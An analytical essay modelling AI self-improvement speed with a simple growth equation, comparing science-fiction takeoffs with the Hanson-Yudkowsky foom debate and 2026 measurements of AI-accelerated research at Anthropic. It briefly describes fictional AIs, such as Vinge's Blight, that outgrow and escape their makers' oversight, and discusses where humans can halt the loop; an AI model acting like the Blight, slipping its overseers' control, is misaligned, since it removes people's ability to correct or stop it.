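Good's argument for an intelligence explosion didn't include a rate of improvement. It therefore fits the Blight, which outgrows its makers within days, as well as the machine economy of *Accelerando*, which takes most of a century. One simple equation covers both:

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

Here I is a system's capability, and dI/dt is its growth rate. The constant c sets the general pace, and k determines how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. If k is 0, a capable system improves no faster than a weak one. If k is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if k is 2, such a system improves four times as fast.

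Each doubling of I takes 2¹⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year:

| k | First four doublings | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year each | 10 years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months | Just under 2 years |

When k is below 1, growth keeps slowing but never stops. When k is 1, capability doubles steadily, like money at compound interest. When k is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time (two years in the last row). Nothing physical can become infinite, so something has to stop such growth before then.

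### Where the novels fit

The Blight's k is above 1, since its doubling time falls from an hour to a second, but Vinge doesn't give enough detail to show how far above. The fall would take about 12 doublings if k were 2 and about 118 if k were 1.1. Vinge doesn't explain what ends this growth, but the Blight seems to have stopped developing by the time it attacks the Beyond. The physics of the Zones then weakens its fleet.

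Computing power in *Accelerando* doubles about every seven and a half months, so k is 1 until matter and energy run short. The planets together have about 8,000 times the mass of Mercury, which is 13 doublings. If the machines had kept doubling the mass they used at that rate after finishing Mercury in the 2050s, they would have run out of planets in about eight years. Earth still exists in the 2080s, so this growth must have slowed. Once the shells around the sun capture all its light, computing power can grow only if the machines compute more efficiently or go to another star, and latency deters the fastest minds from leaving.

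Egan's minds reach a plateau, which the equation can produce only with an extra factor, such as (1 − I/M), where M is the highest capability possible. Growth then slows toward zero as I approaches M, whatever the value of k. In *Diaspora*, minds have only speed and memory left to gain, and hardware limits both. But if M were a million times human capability, the ceiling would make little difference to anyone living through the takeoff.

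### One machine or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 blog posts on whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else, a takeoff they call "foom."

Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools, mostly in secret, until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without taking over any industry. Hanson thought this happened because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which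 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case was different because the tools left their users' brains unchanged. Cats never redesigned the natural selection that produced them, and scientists have built on each other's discoveries for centuries with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite all of itself would have no such fixed part, so he expected its progress to be flat if it was too weak to make useful changes, and explosive otherwise.

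He illustrated the idea with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the graph is an exponential curve. However, this is the case where k is 1, which gives Stross's steady doubling. A blow-up like the Blight's would require the speed to rise more than in proportion to the distance.

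Other critics suspected that k is well below 1, because each small improvement might take exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had acted on our ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and that the later steps towards human intelligence don't seem to have taken exponentially longer. This is some evidence against a very low k, but it depends on knowing how large each step was.

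Hanson argued that if improving the improver matters most, as Yudkowsky's theory holds, then writing and science should have caused the great jumps in economic growth. He thought that farming had more plausibly led to writing than the reverse, and that industry owed more to networks of specialists than to scientific thinking. He also pointed out that a machine able to change anything about itself still needs a way to identify which changes would help.

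Hanson's extrapolation from earlier transitions suggested that the world economy might come to double about once a month. He expected the gains to be shared widely because competitors would copy leaked information, use common standards and depend on each other for supplies. The equation can't settle how widely the gains would be shared, since it doesn't specify whose capability I is. For Vinge and Yudkowsky, it can be that of a single program in one laboratory, while for Stross and Hanson it is that of a whole economy.

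### Why a doubling time isn't enough

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

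That figure is compatible with very different futures. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months:

- If k is 1, three doublings take 10.8 months, and the doubling time never changes.
- If k is 1.1, they take about 10.1 months, because each is 7 per cent shorter than the last.

After three doublings the two curves are three weeks apart, far too little to detect in measurements like these. Yet the curve with k = 1.1 would become infinite after about four and a half years.

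Estimating k requires knowing how the doubling time is changing, and it has been getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The 3.6-month figure is about 110 days. A k above 1 would shorten the doubling time, but so would an increase in c. If developers spend more on computing or find a better way to train models, progress speeds up even if no AI has helped with the research.

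Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to tell such possibilities apart in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by fitting eight curves to each of four measures of capability. One of the curves becomes infinite at a definite date. Three of the measures showed acceleration. The best fit to these three was a pair of straight lines, with a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That looks like a single increase in c. But several curves that keep getting steeper also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate.

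The choice of scale can also change k. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good unit that always means the same amount, as a degree of temperature does. On Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, steady progress appears as a straight line, which means a k of 0. Time horizons over the same period roughly double at regular intervals, which means a k of 1. Both scales measure the same models, and neither is obviously the right one for intelligence.

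### The acceleration at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to ask whether AI is already speeding up AI research. In 2026 a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

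METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

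Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the difference like this:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
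3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough figure for the present is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put the boost to their own work at about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are very uncertain.

In Cotra's third step, k rises as better models add research labour and falls as problems get harder. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating if the supply of computing power stayed fixed. A doubling of the pace rules out the strictest claims that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back all progress, but a shortage could still begin to matter a little later.

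The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) soon responded to METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, taking them to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, it announced that it had met the threshold because of its overall pace and what it expected from future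 models, rather than anything it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If k may be above 1, it makes sense to take expectations into account, because the next doubling could be well under way before anyone finishes measuring the last.

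### Choosing experiments

In *Diaspora*, Radiya values insight over speed when searching for proofs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a similar ability in AI models. Each model attempted eight AI research problems, with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip per attempt. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran them. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

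A model that needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts', however, doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The same runs can therefore be evidence that progress sped up sharply or that it didn't, depending on whether one measures how quickly a model reaches a given result or how good its final result is.

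Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas and found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' official submissions or in any of the human experts' submissions. The problems were easy to score, unlike much real research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, but four problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

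Models do worse when no score is available. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared judgements of which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The model Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers.

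### People and training runs inside the loop

Measured progress looks more like *Accelerando* than *A Fire Upon the Deep*, because it depends on investors, companies and growing numbers of chips, and time horizons double over months rather than seconds. There is also some evidence about whether one company is pulling ahead. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate. That could mean Anthropic is accelerating more than its competitors, but METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks. Anthropic said it had removed evidence from the report because it could help other developers move faster. Hanson had listed such leaks among the things that keep competitors close together.

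No large human organisation takes part in self-improvement in any of the novels. The Blight improves itself while its makers lose track of what it is doing, and the Vile Offspring do not need human workers. At Anthropic, AI does much of the research, but staff still work alongside it.

The novels also mostly leave out training. A model that finds a better training method doesn't become more capable, because the company has to train a successor to use it. Suppose each generation takes three months of research and three months of training. If AI made the research ten times faster, a generation would take 3.3 months instead of six, so progress would be slightly less than twice as fast. Cliff's breeding project in "Crystal Nights" comes closest to showing successive generations being trained, at least until the Phites redesign themselves.

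As long as each improvement needs a new training run, people can stop the loop by not starting one, though a competitor may still start one. The researchers at Vinge's High Lab had no such stopping point, because their network became superhuman while it was running.
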